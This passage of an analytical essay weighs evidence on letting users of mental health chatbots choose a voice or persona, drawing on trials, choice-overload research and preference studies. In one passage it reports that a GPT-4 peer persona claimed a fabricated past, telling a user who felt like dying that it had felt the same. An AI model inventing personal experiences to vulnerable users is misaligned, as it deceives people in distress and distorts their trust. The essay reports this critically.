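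If Birk and Mandryk are right, the skeptics need to change their position only slightly. Choice could strengthen whatever effect the app has, good or bad, even though it wouldn't heal anyone by itself. Designers should then improve the therapy content first, since offering a choice of persona alongside poor advice could make clients take that advice more seriously. Birk and Mandryk also found that the pattern was strongest in people who felt less connected to others, which probably describes many chatbot users.

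This result calls for caution. The people who customized their avatars averaged 32 years old and the others nearly 38, a gap too large to be chance in groups of this size. The researchers adjusted for age and call the study "quasi-experimental", but the groups may also have differed in other ways. Customizing also changed the exercise itself, because users looked at an angry version of a face they had designed. As at Clemson, the avatar represented the user.

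Birk and Mandryk mention another study, more relevant to approachability, in which customizing an avatar reduced dropout from a daily breathing exercise over three weeks. At Clemson, a payment for completion would have hidden this benefit.

Content and character are also harder to separate when a chatbot can play any role. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), one participant made a chatbot act as their PhD supervisor to understand what the supervisor expected. Another had it play an ex-partner and expressed regrets they had never voiced. In both cases, the choice of role determined what the conversation was about. Skeptics have a stronger case when the options differ only in how they sound.

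### Trials that could settle the question

Both main trials are out of date for anyone designing a voice menu. The Zurich chatbot could not speak or understand free text, and the Clemson trial predates ChatGPT. Good voices now sound far more human, so choosing one might matter more than choosing an emoji style did in 2017, though it might matter less if every option is pleasant.

No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned people either to choose a chatbot's voice or to be given one. The closest is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a trial by OpenAI and MIT that used ChatGPT's advanced voice mode. The experimenters set the voice's manner to "engaging" or "neutral", so the trial can't show whether choosing helps.

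Designing such a trial is awkward because, as *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* points out, researchers can't randomly assign people to a treatment and also have them choose it, unless they lie. They can, however, randomize who gets to choose, as a minority of the therapy trials did. This design is called a doubly randomized preference trial, because chance also decides which voice goes to each client who may not choose. *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials* gives a model for analyzing the results, in which each client's score is

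μ + τ + ν + π + ε

Here μ is the overall average, and τ is the advantage of one voice over another for everybody. ν is selection, the tendency of people who prefer a certain voice to score higher or lower whichever voice they get. π is fit, the extra benefit of getting the voice one prefers, and ε is random variation.

The model has no term for the act of choosing, so someone who prefers a voice is assumed to benefit from it equally whether they picked it or were assigned it at random. In the usual version of this design, a benefit of choosing would therefore be mistaken for fit or selection.

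Researchers could solve this by also asking all participants which voice they prefer before randomizing them, as many therapy trials do. According to *A novel preference-informed complementary trial (PICT) design for clinical trial research*, this has worked where preferences were weak. With two voices, A and B, three comparisons would then separate the effects:

| Comparison | What it measures |
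|---|---|
| People who prefer A and chose it, against people who prefer A and got it at random | The act of choosing |
| People who got the voice they prefer at random, against people who got the other one | Fit |
| People who prefer A, against people who prefer B, averaged over both voices | Selection |

Disappointment would still have some effect on the comparison for fit, but not on the comparison for choosing, because everyone in that one gets what they asked for.

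A simpler method is to give each member of a control group the persona that another user chose. If one client picks a low, slow female voice, a randomly selected control client gets the same voice. Both groups then hear the same voices equally often, so the choosers can't have better results just because they avoided the bad ones. This design is especially useful when people can adjust many features, because two users will rarely choose the same combination independently. It doesn't separate the effect of choosing from the effect of having a persona that suits the user, but a designer deciding whether to keep a menu may not need to.

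The full trial would have to be large. If choosing adds the 0.20 points left over in the Zurich experiment, the effect is about 0.22 standard deviations. By the same rule of thumb as for return visits, each group then needs about 320 people. Only half of the people assigned one of two voices at random will get the one they prefer, so the trial needs 320 people who choose and 640 who don't, or 960 in total. If only 30% of clients have a real preference, as with therapists' gender in England and Wales, the total rises to about 3,200. Few universities could recruit that many people with depression, but the developers of an app that already has a voice menu could run the trial by hiding the menu from some new clients.

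## Whether a comfortable voice leads to disclosure and better wellbeing

Supporters of a voice menu expect a client who likes the voice to trust the chatbot and therefore confide in it, keep coming back and eventually feel better. Researchers have found correlations for most of these steps, but the correlations don't prove that liking the voice helps anyone recover.

Suppose the correlation between comfort and disclosure is 0.6, and the correlation between disclosure and recovery is also 0.6. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0.6 would be unusually strong in this field.) The correlation between comfort and recovery could then be as high as 1 or as low as

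0.6 × 0.6 − (1 − 0.6²) = −0.28

Clients who feel more comfortable could recover slightly less well, for example if a soothing voice got them talking but also led them to put off seeing a doctor. To rule this out, researchers have to assign voices at random and measure the same people's wellbeing. MIT and OpenAI did this in their four-week trial, although the participants were ordinary adults rather than people seeking help for depression.

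### Feeling understood and believing the advice

A user can feel close to a chatbot without believing what it says. *Collective Voice* (Choi, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) studied 26 women with eating disorders, recruited through online support groups. Each woman texted with two chatbots for ten days each, in random order. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4 and gave similar advice. WellnessBot played a lay mentor. RecoveryTeller claimed to have recovered from an eating disorder, and usually told a short story about its own struggles before suggesting anything. The researchers told the women beforehand that these experiences were simulated.

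At the end, the women compared the two:

| | RecoveryTeller | WellnessBot | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| Emotional support | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Willingness to communicate | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Trust | 7 | 5 | 14 |
| Informational support | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Preferred overall | 9 | 13 | 4 |

Most of the women felt closer to RecoveryTeller, but more preferred WellnessBot than RecoveryTeller, and over half trusted the two equally. In interviews, some said RecoveryTeller understood them better but they wouldn't rely on it for information. One trusted it less because it kept insisting it had been through exactly the same things. Others trusted its advice more because it seemed to come from experience, so the persona didn't lower trust in general.

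The stronger bond didn't make the women talk more either. They exchanged 1,022 pairs of messages with RecoveryTeller and 1,295 with WellnessBot, though a few very talkative days with WellnessBot account for some of this gap. Their messages to RecoveryTeller were also slightly shorter (27 syllables against 29). But use of WellnessBot declined significantly over the ten days for 12 women, compared with 6 for RecoveryTeller, so the bond may have helped keep people coming back.

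Some of the trust also rested on a misunderstanding. Several women assumed that RecoveryTeller drew on the stories of real people who had recovered, but the researchers had no vetted collection of such stories and had only instructed GPT-4 to speak as a recovered peer. One woman told the chatbot that she often felt like dying and asked whether it had ever felt that way. It replied that it had, although it had no such past. Choi and colleagues read the conversations every day in case they needed to step in, which the makers of an ordinary app are unlikely to do.

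The persona also discouraged one woman, because it spoke as someone who had already recovered and she hadn't. These results come from a text chat, so they apply to voices only indirectly. But a shared life story made no difference to how much 14 of 26 women trusted the chatbot, so a pleasant voice alone probably won't do much more to build trust.

### Typing and talking

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the MIT and OpenAI trial, in which participants received ChatGPT accounts and were asked to use them for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished, sending and receiving more than 300,000 messages.

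The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, talk to an engaging voice, or talk to a neutral voice. The engaging voice had instructions to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions. The neutral voice had instructions to stay formal and efficient whatever the user was feeling. They also randomly varied the topics. One group got a personal question each day, such as when they had last felt very sad, another got impersonal questions about things like recycling or budgeting, and a third could talk about anything. This made nine combinations, with about 109 people in each.

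To measure self-disclosure, the team had a language model score every message from 1 to 3 for personal information, thoughts and feelings. For information, mentioning a job at a bakery would score 2 and describing years of insomnia would score 3. People who typed disclosed the most. Those with the engaging voice disclosed more than those with the neutral one, but they didn't express more feeling. A livelier voice may therefore get people to share more facts about themselves but not to say more about how they feel, which a depressed client probably needs to do.

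The scoring may exaggerate the advantage of typing, because the language model gave each message the highest level it fitted, and people tend to put more into a typed message than into a spoken turn. For example, five sentences about someone's week, one of them a painful confession, would score 3 as a single typed message. If the person said them aloud in five turns, one turn would score 3 and the others 1, for an average of 1.4. This affects the comparison between the two voices much less.

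The text version of ChatGPT also showed more signs of emotion or familiarity than either voice version, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the companion paper on the trial. Participants may have been responding to what it wrote rather than to the act of typing. Nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, so some may also have felt self-conscious about talking to it.

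Outside the trial, the pattern was reversed. The companion paper also analyzed 398,707 ordinary ChatGPT conversations from late 2024, and most of the emotional cues it looked for were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in typed ones. The likely reason is that these users had chosen how to communicate. Someone who wants to talk through a breakup may prefer to speak, and someone who wants help with a spreadsheet will usually type. (Longer conversations were also more likely to contain at least one cue.)

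ChatGPT's older, more mechanical voice mode triggered slightly more of these cues than its newer, more natural one. This may be because people had had less time to get used to the new mode, but the result doesn't support the idea that a more lifelike voice automatically draws out more feeling.

### Being taken for a person

Fear of judgment is one reason people hold back. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025), a short overview of research on conversational interfaces, describes a study by Pickard and Roster in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to an animated character or a human interviewer. In another study, people were more willing to disclose to something labelled an "algorithm" than to a person or an AI assistant. Both results fit the interview experiment in which people feared judgment less when they believed software was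 in control.

Other experiments had different results. In one, users disclosed more to a chatbot that the researchers had introduced as human. In a 2025 experiment, a more human-like style had no significant effect on disclosure, but the experiment had only 30 participants and could have missed a sizable effect. Cox acknowledges conflicting findings on how human a chatbot should seem.

Both results could be right, but for different clients. A man who is ashamed of his drinking may find it easier to tell software that can't think less of him, while a widow may see little point in describing her grief to software that can't sympathize. This is speculation, but it would explain why adding human traits sometimes helps and sometimes doesn't. It would also be a reason to let clients choose how human the chatbot seems, although no mental health service could honestly present its chatbot as a person.

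Memory raises a similar problem. Cox and colleagues found that people who used a chatbot with no memory between sessions said they did not feel judged, and one compared it to writing a journal. In earlier work by Cox, a chatbot that accurately recalled what users had said raised privacy concerns. But a client who has to explain a bereavement again every evening may give up. ChatGPT's memory was on for everyone in the MIT and OpenAI trial, so the trial can't show how memory affected disclosure.

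### Wellbeing after four weeks

Fang and colleagues measured four outcomes: loneliness (scored from 1 to 4), contact with real people (0 to 5), emotional dependence (1 to 5) and problematic use (1 to 5). The statements used to measure dependence included "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot", and those for problematic use included one about losing sleep over the chatbot.

In the first published results, people who talked to either ChatGPT voice were less lonely and less dependent, and had fewer signs of problematic use, than people who typed for the same amount of time. These apparent advantages faded with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. People who spent a lot of time with that voice had less contact with others and more problematic use than people who spent as long typing.

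Comparing people who used the chatbot "for the same amount of time" can be misleading, because the voice itself can affect how long people talk. The researchers assigned the voice at random but let people choose their hours. Suppose an engaging voice leads mildly lonely people to have long sessions, while only very lonely people type for that long. Heavy users with the engaging voice would then be less lonely than heavy users who typed, even if the voice had no effect on anyone's loneliness.

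In the abstract of a revised version, Fang and colleagues no longer mention an advantage for voice. They report finding no significant effects of how people communicated or what they discussed. With about 327 people in each of the three modes, the trial had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations between any two. An engaging voice could still have a small effect on loneliness or dependence, but a large average effect over four weeks is unlikely. The effect could be larger for people with depression or over a longer period.

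Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Among the heaviest-using tenth, contact with other people fell, while dependence and problematic use rose. The most common combination in that tenth was the engaging voice with no set topic. This could be chance, since the tenth had only about 98 people across nine combinations, but it is the trial's main hint that an appealing voice might encourage excessive use.

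Nobody randomly assigned people to heavy use, though, so heavy use may make people worse off, or people may use the chatbot more when their lives are already going badly. Someone who loses a job or a partner in the second week, for example, may both talk to the chatbot more and become lonelier.

On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the trial than at the start, but they also spent less time with others. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change might have happened anyway. Guingrich and Graziano included such a group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either texting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. People who wanted company more saw the chatbot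 as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it affected their relationships more.

Research on human therapists has found a similar gap between what people like and what helps them. For example, clients clearly prefer a therapist of their own race but recover hardly any better with one.

### The result on voices of the opposite gender

In the trial, people whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender were lonelier at the end (β = 0.17) and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot (β = 0.16) than people whose chatbot had a voice of their own gender. β is the estimated difference between the two groups.

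The researchers randomly gave each person either Ember, which sounds like a man, or Sol, which sounds like a woman. Some press reports wrongly said that participants given a voice of a different gender from their own had chosen it. Random assignment rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that lonely people prefer voices of the opposite gender. But the result is only about people who got such a voice by chance, and a woman who picks a male voice because she finds women harder to talk to might react quite differently.

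Random assignment doesn't rule out every other explanation. The trial used only one voice of each gender, so the result could come from those particular voices rather than their gender. For example, women may have found Ember's manner irritating when men didn't. More than 60% of the people recruited also didn't finish. If a voice of the opposite gender kept some lonely people in the trial who would otherwise have quit, those who finished in that group could have been lonelier on average even if the voice made no one lonelier.

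The analysis was exploratory: the researchers had not committed to this comparison before collecting the data. They had also measured trust, empathy, attraction to the chatbot, personality and several other characteristics. If they tested a dozen characteristics against each of the four outcomes, two or three of those 48 tests would be expected to be "significant" at the usual 5% threshold even if nothing had any effect. Loneliness and dependence tend to go together, so finding a result on both is weaker evidence than finding results on two unrelated outcomes.

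The differences are also small. If β is in points on the questionnaires, the extra 0.17 on loneliness adds up to about 1.4 points across eight questions, slightly more than changing one answer from "rarely" to "sometimes". The extra 0.16 on dependence adds up to less than one step on one of five questions. If β is in standard deviations instead, both differences are about a sixth of a standard deviation, which is still small.

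Fang and colleagues don't mention the gender result in their revised abstract, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison. If the result holds up, it would modestly support matching the voice to the client's gender over giving everyone a female voice, which would always give men a voice of the opposite gender. For now, it is too uncertain to determine a default. In the Yonsei study of counseling chatbots, the agent's gender had no effect on companionship on its own.

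### Whether confiding helps

Even if a voice does get people to say more, saying more has to do them some good. The best-known evidence comes from experiments in which people write privately about upsetting events. Joanne Frattaroli pooled 146 of them in 2006 and found an average benefit of about 0.15 standard deviations. A chatbot might do better than a blank page because it answers. In a 2018 experiment by Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner, people felt better after talking about their emotions than after talking about facts, whether they believed that their partner was a chatbot or a person. (It was always a person.)

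The MIT and OpenAI trial also tests whether confiding in a chatbot improves wellbeing, because it randomly chose which participants got personal questions. Those participants talked about their feelings more than the others. In the first analysis, they ended up slightly lonelier than people who could talk about anything, though also less dependent on the chatbot. In the revised version, the topic made no significant difference. This is evidence against a large benefit from confiding in a chatbot for the average person. However, many of the questions were mild, such as which concert had been memorable, and answering a set question is different from finally telling someone that you are depressed.

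Some people improve with a chatbot. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a 12-week trial in which distressed university students used a conversational AI platform, attended face-to-face group therapy or were placed on a waiting list. At the end, the students using the AI were less anxious than those in group therapy. Those who felt a stronger alliance with the AI used it more and improved more as a result.

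This is the closest any trial has come to connecting the bond with recovery, but the researchers didn't randomly assign students to stronger or weaker bonds. A student whose anxiety lifts in the third week will probably think better of the chatbot and keep using it. To test whether the bond causes the improvement, researchers would have to strengthen it for some students, perhaps with a better voice, and leave the rest of the program unchanged.

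A supportive manner may also matter less than who offers the support. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) followed 296 students in their first semester at university. For two weeks, some texted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be consistently supportive, others with a randomly chosen fellow student, and the rest wrote short journal entries. Texting with Sam did not provide the same psychological benefits as texting with a fellow student, even though the fellow students had no instructions based on relationship science and may not have been particularly supportive. One explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend.

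### When it becomes too easy to confide

Critics of warm, appealing voices worry that clients will become dependent on the chatbot or share things they later regret. Supporters reply that clients can't get help with a problem they never mention. The disagreement is hard to settle because both sides cite the same feelings as evidence. Researchers who study approachability treat trust in the chatbot and attraction to it as signs of success, but in the MIT and OpenAI trial, people with more trust and social attraction also had higher emotional dependence and problematic use.

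Trust may lead to dependence, or people who already depend on a chatbot may convince themselves to trust it. It is also unclear how much of this dependence is harmful. One statement on the questionnaire is "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available." Someone who has panic attacks at three in the morning could have good reasons to agree. Their dependence would be more worrying if they also stopped calling friends, so it is useful to measure social contact as well.

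*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* compared 89 people who were encouraged to use commercial chatbots for social and emotional conversations with 60 who carried on as usual. After five weeks, the first group felt more attached to AI. However, in the first analysis of the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who began with high dependence and problematic use improved more with the engaging voice than with text. This is the opposite of what critics would predict, but it comes from a subgroup, and the analysis adjusted for time spent.

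Clients can also lose a voice they have grown attached to. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky in May 2024, after the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like her. In OpenAI's survey of 4,076 voice users, the heaviest users reported slightly more distress than others when the chatbot's voice or personality changed. Losing a voice would matter more to a client who could talk only to that voice than to someone with no preference. Developers who offer a choice of voices therefore have some duty to keep them available.

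A single conversation with the chatbot is enough to harm someone's privacy, however little they use it. Cox describes disclosure as weighing risks against benefits. A kind voice makes the risk feel smaller, but the company stores the same words whatever the voice. Speech can also be riskier than text, since other people in the house may overhear it and a recording can identify the speaker. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of Replika €5 million for breaking privacy rules.

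Caution doesn't seem to protect people much, since most of the Americans in the KFF poll who had uploaded medical information to an AI tool were worried about its privacy. Researchers know very little about whether people regret what they disclose, because they count disclosures on the day and hardly ever ask about regret a month later. That question would be easy to add to a trial. Meanwhile, designers could reduce the possible harm by storing less and letting clients delete a conversation as easily as they started it.

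### Clients who would otherwise get no help

Supporters of approachable chatbots also reply that many people confide in nobody, whereas critics compare confiding in a chatbot with confiding in friends or a therapist. Choi and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 23% of people with an eating disorder seek specialized treatment, often after 10 to 15 years. For the rest, some dependence on a chatbot may be better than confiding in nobody.

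Some evidence suggests that isolated people can benefit. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of severely lonely students in China. Loneliness fell more among those who talked to Replika than among those who received standard psychological support, and the difference was still there after five months. The students who used Replika also became less anxious in social situations, which suggests that a chatbot doesn't necessarily replace human contact. Severely lonely people may benefit more than the average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial, but the Replika study can't show whether the chatbot's voice or persona contributed.

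Harm to a small group of heavy users could outweigh the benefit of reaching a few more people with a warmer voice. Suppose the voice brings in five new clients for every 100 an app already has, and each of the five improves by 0.3 standard deviations. Making ten of the existing clients worse by 0.15 standard deviations would cancel that gain. Many people would still consider the trade worthwhile, because the new clients had no help before. Even so, an app with a very appealing voice should also watch for clients whose use keeps climbing.

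A chatbot that is easy to approach could also lead people to other care. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that the investigators in the student trial wrote that conversational AI is probably best suited "as an adjunct or early intervention tool". On that view, a good voice is useful if it helps a client who has told nobody about their depression to tell the chatbot and then a doctor. If the client never goes beyond the chatbot, its comfortable voice may be part of the reason they don't get other care.

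Nobody has shown that a better voice brings in people who would otherwise seek no help. Everyone in these trials had already agreed to take part, and participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial got $100 for finishing. Someone too ashamed to open a mental health app is unlikely to sign up for a study of one. A developer could test whether voice draws such people in by randomly varying it in the app's advertisements or on its download page, and counting how many people start a first conversation and how many of them have never sought help before.

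## How many options to offer

Each voice added to the menu makes a client more likely to find one they can talk to. It also gives other clients another sample to listen to before they start, and the developer another version to build and test. The first few voices bring most of the benefit, but each later one still adds listening time and development work.

### Why each added voice helps less

Take an app with 1,000 new clients who want to talk aloud. All the numbers in this table are invented.

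| Voices on the menu | Clients who can accept at least one | Gain from the last voice | Clients left if 10 give up for each voice after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 820 | | 820 |
| 2 | 910 | 90 | 900 |
| 3 | 945 | 35 | 925 |
| 4 | 960 | 15 | 930 |
| 5 | 967 | 7 | 927 |
| 6 | 970 | 3 | 920 |

The gain shrinks because fewer clients still lack an acceptable voice. In this example, four voices are best if 10 clients give up for each extra voice. Three would be best if 20 gave up, and five voices if only 5 did. So if the gains shrink about this fast, even a rough guess about how much a menu puts people off narrows the answer a good deal.

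They shrink this fast only if the designer adds the most useful voice each time. If the first voice is a calm, middle-aged woman's, a similar second voice would help almost nobody, even if testers loved both. The next voice should suit people the first puts off.

Real menus show which option people like best, but to decide how many voices to build, a designer needs to know which ones clients would refuse. In the Zurich experiment by Nißen and colleagues, 59% of people chose the peer. The four counselors that Ntinga and colleagues offered in South Africa attracted 45, 26, 25 and 24 people, so even the least popular was the favorite of a fifth of users. But many of the people who picked the least popular counselor would probably have been fine with the most popular one.

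Designers who are happy with the first voice may also underestimate how much a longer menu matters to other people. In six experiments with 10,092 American adults, *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others' Preferences* found that people consistently underestimated how much the number of options affects others' liking for what they choose.

### The jam experiment and its successors

An experiment with jam did much to popularise the idea that too many options put people off. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a display in an upscale Californian grocery store, sometimes with 6 jams and sometimes with 24. According to *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, 60% of passers-by stopped at the larger display and 40% at the smaller one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one. For every 100 people who walked past, about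 2 bought jam when there were 24 kinds and 12 did when there were 6.

Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose from 6 or 30 chocolates. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder, and they were less satisfied with the chocolate they picked (5.5 against 6.3 on a seven-point scale).

Later experiments often failed to find the effect. One repeated the jam study with 504 people in an upscale German supermarket and got a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, compared with 0.77 in the original. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) pooled 63 comparisons from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants in all. On average, a larger selection made people worse off by 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing.

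Effects varied widely around this average from one experiment to another. The estimated variance of the true effects was 0.12, a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the true effects follow a bell curve, most lie between roughly −0.7, where more options help a lot, and 0.7, where they do a lot of harm. Much of this spread came from a few experiments with extreme results in both directions.

These experiments also compared much longer lists than most voice menus. The small selections had 7 options on average and the large ones 34, so ChatGPT's nine voices would be closer to a small selection. In only three of the 63 comparisons did the larger selection have 12 options or fewer:

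| Options compared | What people chose | Harm from the larger selection (d) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 10 | Various products | 0.48 | 69 |
| 3 and 12 | Chocolates | −0.17 | 60 |
| 3 and 12 | Red wine | −0.08 | 280 |

These comparisons average almost exactly zero with the weights that Scheibehenne and colleagues gave them. That is mildly reassuring for an app with ten voices, but it may not apply to people opening a depression app, who are usually in a worse state than people buying wine.

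Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2010), in *Commentary on Scheibehenne, Greifeneder, and Todd Choice Overload*, replied that an average across such different situations is not informative, and that the interesting question is when overload occurs. Their later, larger analysis, *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (2015), pooled 99 results from 7,202 people and found that overload is more likely when the decision is difficult, the set of options is complex, people are unsure what they want, or they mainly want to get the choice over with. Once the analysis took these four conditions into account, the overall effect of a larger selection was significant.

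In some of the experiments in the earlier analysis, the effect of a larger selection depended heavily on the conditions. People choosing among pencils did slightly better with 30 than with 6 when the pencils differed in only one feature (d = −0.12), but much worse with the larger selection when they differed in six (d = 0.81). In another experiment, a large selection of chocolates made hardly any difference to people who could take their time (d = 0.08), but people in a hurry did much worse with it (d = 1.21). Each of the chocolate figures comes from only 21 people.

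### Choosing a voice while unwell

Of the four conditions, wanting to get the choice over with probably applies to most clients in distress, because they opened the app to talk about something and have to get through the menu first.

Fewer people are unsure of their preferences. A woman who can't talk to men knows what she needs, and people with clear preferences tend to benefit from a larger selection. A client who doesn't mind, like most of the therapy patients in England and Wales, can pick the first voice. Choosing is hardest for someone who feels that the voice matters but can't tell which one would help.

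Illness may put people in that position. *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* describes research by Hu and colleagues in which very anxious people had more trouble deciding, and were more likely to put off the decision, when they had more options. Its authors knew of no study on whether depression has the same effect, but they think it could, because depressed people often have little energy or motivation to compare options.

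The designer has some control over the other two conditions. Picking a voice isn't a difficult decision if clients know they can change it later, so the designer should mention this in the menu. Complexity depends on how much the voices differ and in how many ways. A shopper can see a whole shelf of jams at once, but a client has to play voices one at a time and remember the earlier ones. Playing nine eight-second samples takes 72 seconds, compared with 24 seconds for three. Choosing a voice could therefore become tiring with fewer options than choosing a jam did, but nobody seems to have tested this.

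### What people would trade for a better voice

A developer who pays for a fifth voice has less to spend on the rest of the chatbot. Angermayr, Neuendorf and Scherr (2026), from the University of Augsburg in Germany, ran two online studies with American adults to measure what people value in the rest. They reported the results in *Patient-Centered Communication Preferences in AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots*.

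The first used best-worst scaling, which makes people choose between features, because people tend to call nearly everything important when they rate features one by one. Each of the 414 participants read about someone with symptoms of anxiety, depression or bipolar disorder. In each of 18 rounds, they then saw four features of a consultation and picked the most and least important for getting advice. Each participant saw all 24 features three times.

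A feature's score is the number of times people called it most important, minus the number of times they called it least important, divided by the number of times they saw it. For "attentiveness and listening skills" that is

(506 − 56) / (414 × 3) = 0.36

Scores can range from −1 to 1. Listening ranked first in its group of eight features. Empathy and emotional support ranked sixth, with a score of −0.04.

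None of the 24 features was a voice, a gender or a persona. The closest were the provider's communication style (−0.25) and how well the patient knows and feels comfortable with the provider (−0.50), which came seventh and eighth in the same group as listening. Participants compared features only within that group, so the negative scores show that people preferred a provider who listens to one they know, not that they saw no value in familiarity. The list had to apply to online clinicians and patient communities as well as chatbots.

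The second study was a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between complete products and researchers infer from their choices how much each feature matters. It used the two best features from each of the three groups in the first study. The 268 participants each saw eight pairs of imaginary chatbots. Each chatbot had either a weak or a strong version of every feature, such as a "brief overview" or a "detailed explanation" of medical matters.

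The model gives each strong version a weight. A chatbot's total, V, is the sum of its weights, and the chance that someone picks chatbot A over chatbot B is

1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

The last column below applies this formula to two chatbots that differ in one feature only, for a person with average weights.

| Strong version of the feature | Weight | Chance of picking the chatbot that has it |
|---|---|---|
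| Reflective listening | 1.26 | 78% |
| Checking for several symptoms | 1.25 | 78% |
| Direct contact with a health community | 1.09 | 75% |
| Ongoing follow-up | 0.87 | 70% |
| Detailed explanation | 0.83 | 70% |
| Wide scope of help | 0.62 | 65% |

In reflective listening, the chatbot restates what the client has said in its own words before giving advice. This raised participants' preference for a chatbot about twice as much as a wide scope of help did. But a chatbot with both detailed explanations and a wide scope (0.83 + 0.62 = 1.45) would score slightly higher than one that offered only reflective listening. About half the participants had experienced depression, and Angermayr and colleagues found no significant difference between their preferences and those of the other participants.

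Adding the voice's gender to such an experiment could easily produce a misleading result. Suppose half the participants want a female voice as much as they want reflective listening, and the other half want a male voice just as much. The average weight for a female voice would be zero, the same as if nobody cared about the voice's gender. To avoid this, researchers would have to look at how weights vary between people, or offer "a voice of the gender you prefer" as the feature.

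Kim, Oh and colleagues did include the chatbot's appearance in a similar study of mental health chatbots. People cared most about price and being able to reach a professional counselor, but they also preferred a more human-like chatbot. Jagemann, Stegemann and colleagues (2024) had 2,108 people in Germany choose between treatments that differed in provider, content, cost and waiting time (*Gender differences in preferences for mental health apps in the general population*). Cost accounted for 55% of the total influence on their choices and the provider for 31%. These percentages depend on the range of options offered, so cost would have counted for less if the prices had been closer together.

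A persona therefore probably matters less than price and access to a human when people decide whether to use an app. It could still matter a lot to what they say while using it, but these experiments can't show that because participants only read descriptions of chatbots and never talked to one. Many may not have wanted to talk to one. In the second Augsburg study's full sample of 1,011 people, Neuendorf et al. found that 12.3% would most likely choose a chatbot in the situation described and 60.8% a clinician in person.

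For a developer with a limited budget, I would give good listening a much higher priority than a fifth voice. A second voice is harder to rank, because some clients may be unable to use the app without it.

### Four ways to arrange the choice

| Arrangement | Effort before the first conversation | Clients it serves badly |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed voice | None | Anyone who can't talk to that voice |
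| Two to four distinct voices | About half a minute | People with less common needs |
| A large menu | A minute or more | Tired or anxious clients who feel they should compare everything |
| A default that clients can change at any time | None | People who need another voice but leave before finding it |

A default voice with alternatives in the settings helps only if clients find the alternatives. In the invented example, one voice suits 820 clients and six voices suit 970. If the app starts everyone on the first voice and puts the other five in the settings, it can keep up to 150 more clients than it would with one voice. It does better than the four-voice menu, which keeps 930, only if more than 110 of those 150 find the settings before they give up. That is nearly three-quarters of them, and many people never change a default.

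Choosing a voice could be much easier if the first screen showed three or four distinct voices, with one already selected and a start button underneath. Clients with no preference could start with one tap, while others would immediately see that there are alternatives, with a link to any remaining voices. No study seems to have compared such layouts in a mental health app, so this is a judgment from the research on overload and preferences.

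People also disagree about who should make the choice. In *Designing Chatbots to Treat Depression in Youth*, an interview study, 13 participants (92%) talked about personalization, including the chatbot's gender and avatar. Some wanted to personalize the chatbot themselves, some wanted the chatbot to do it, and others wanted to share control. Some wanted to set it up once at the start, and others wanted it to keep adapting. A default that clients can change comes closest to satisfying all of them, because those who don't want control can keep the default.

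### What each persona costs to test

Good synthetic voices have become cheap, so testing may now cost more than the voices. How much testing a new persona needs depends on what it changes. If the app writes a reply as text and then reads it aloud, a new voice doesn't change the wording, and testers mainly have to check how it sounds in painful conversations. A new role needs more testing because it changes what the chatbot says.

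Some products blur this distinction by giving each voice its own personality. Fang and colleagues, for example, instructed their neutral voice to keep the interaction "professional and distant". A chatbot with those instructions might react differently when a client hints at suicide, so the developer should test it as a separate chatbot.

To be 95% sure that a persona mishandles fewer than 1 in 100 conversations about suicide, the developer needs about 300 test conversations without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. Four voices in three roles make 12 combinations, which need about 3,600 conversations in total, and the developer has to repeat them whenever the underlying model changes. Simulated clients can hold most of these conversations, but clinicians have to check at least some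 of the answers. If the voices only read out the text, the developer can test the content of the three roles with about 900 conversations and check the voices separately.

### Details of the menu

Some clients would close the app on hearing the wrong voice, so it helps to let them choose one before the first conversation. Others will have a better idea of what they want after that conversation. An app can serve both groups by starting in text, offering the voices when the client first asks to talk aloud, and mentioning once after that conversation that the client can switch.

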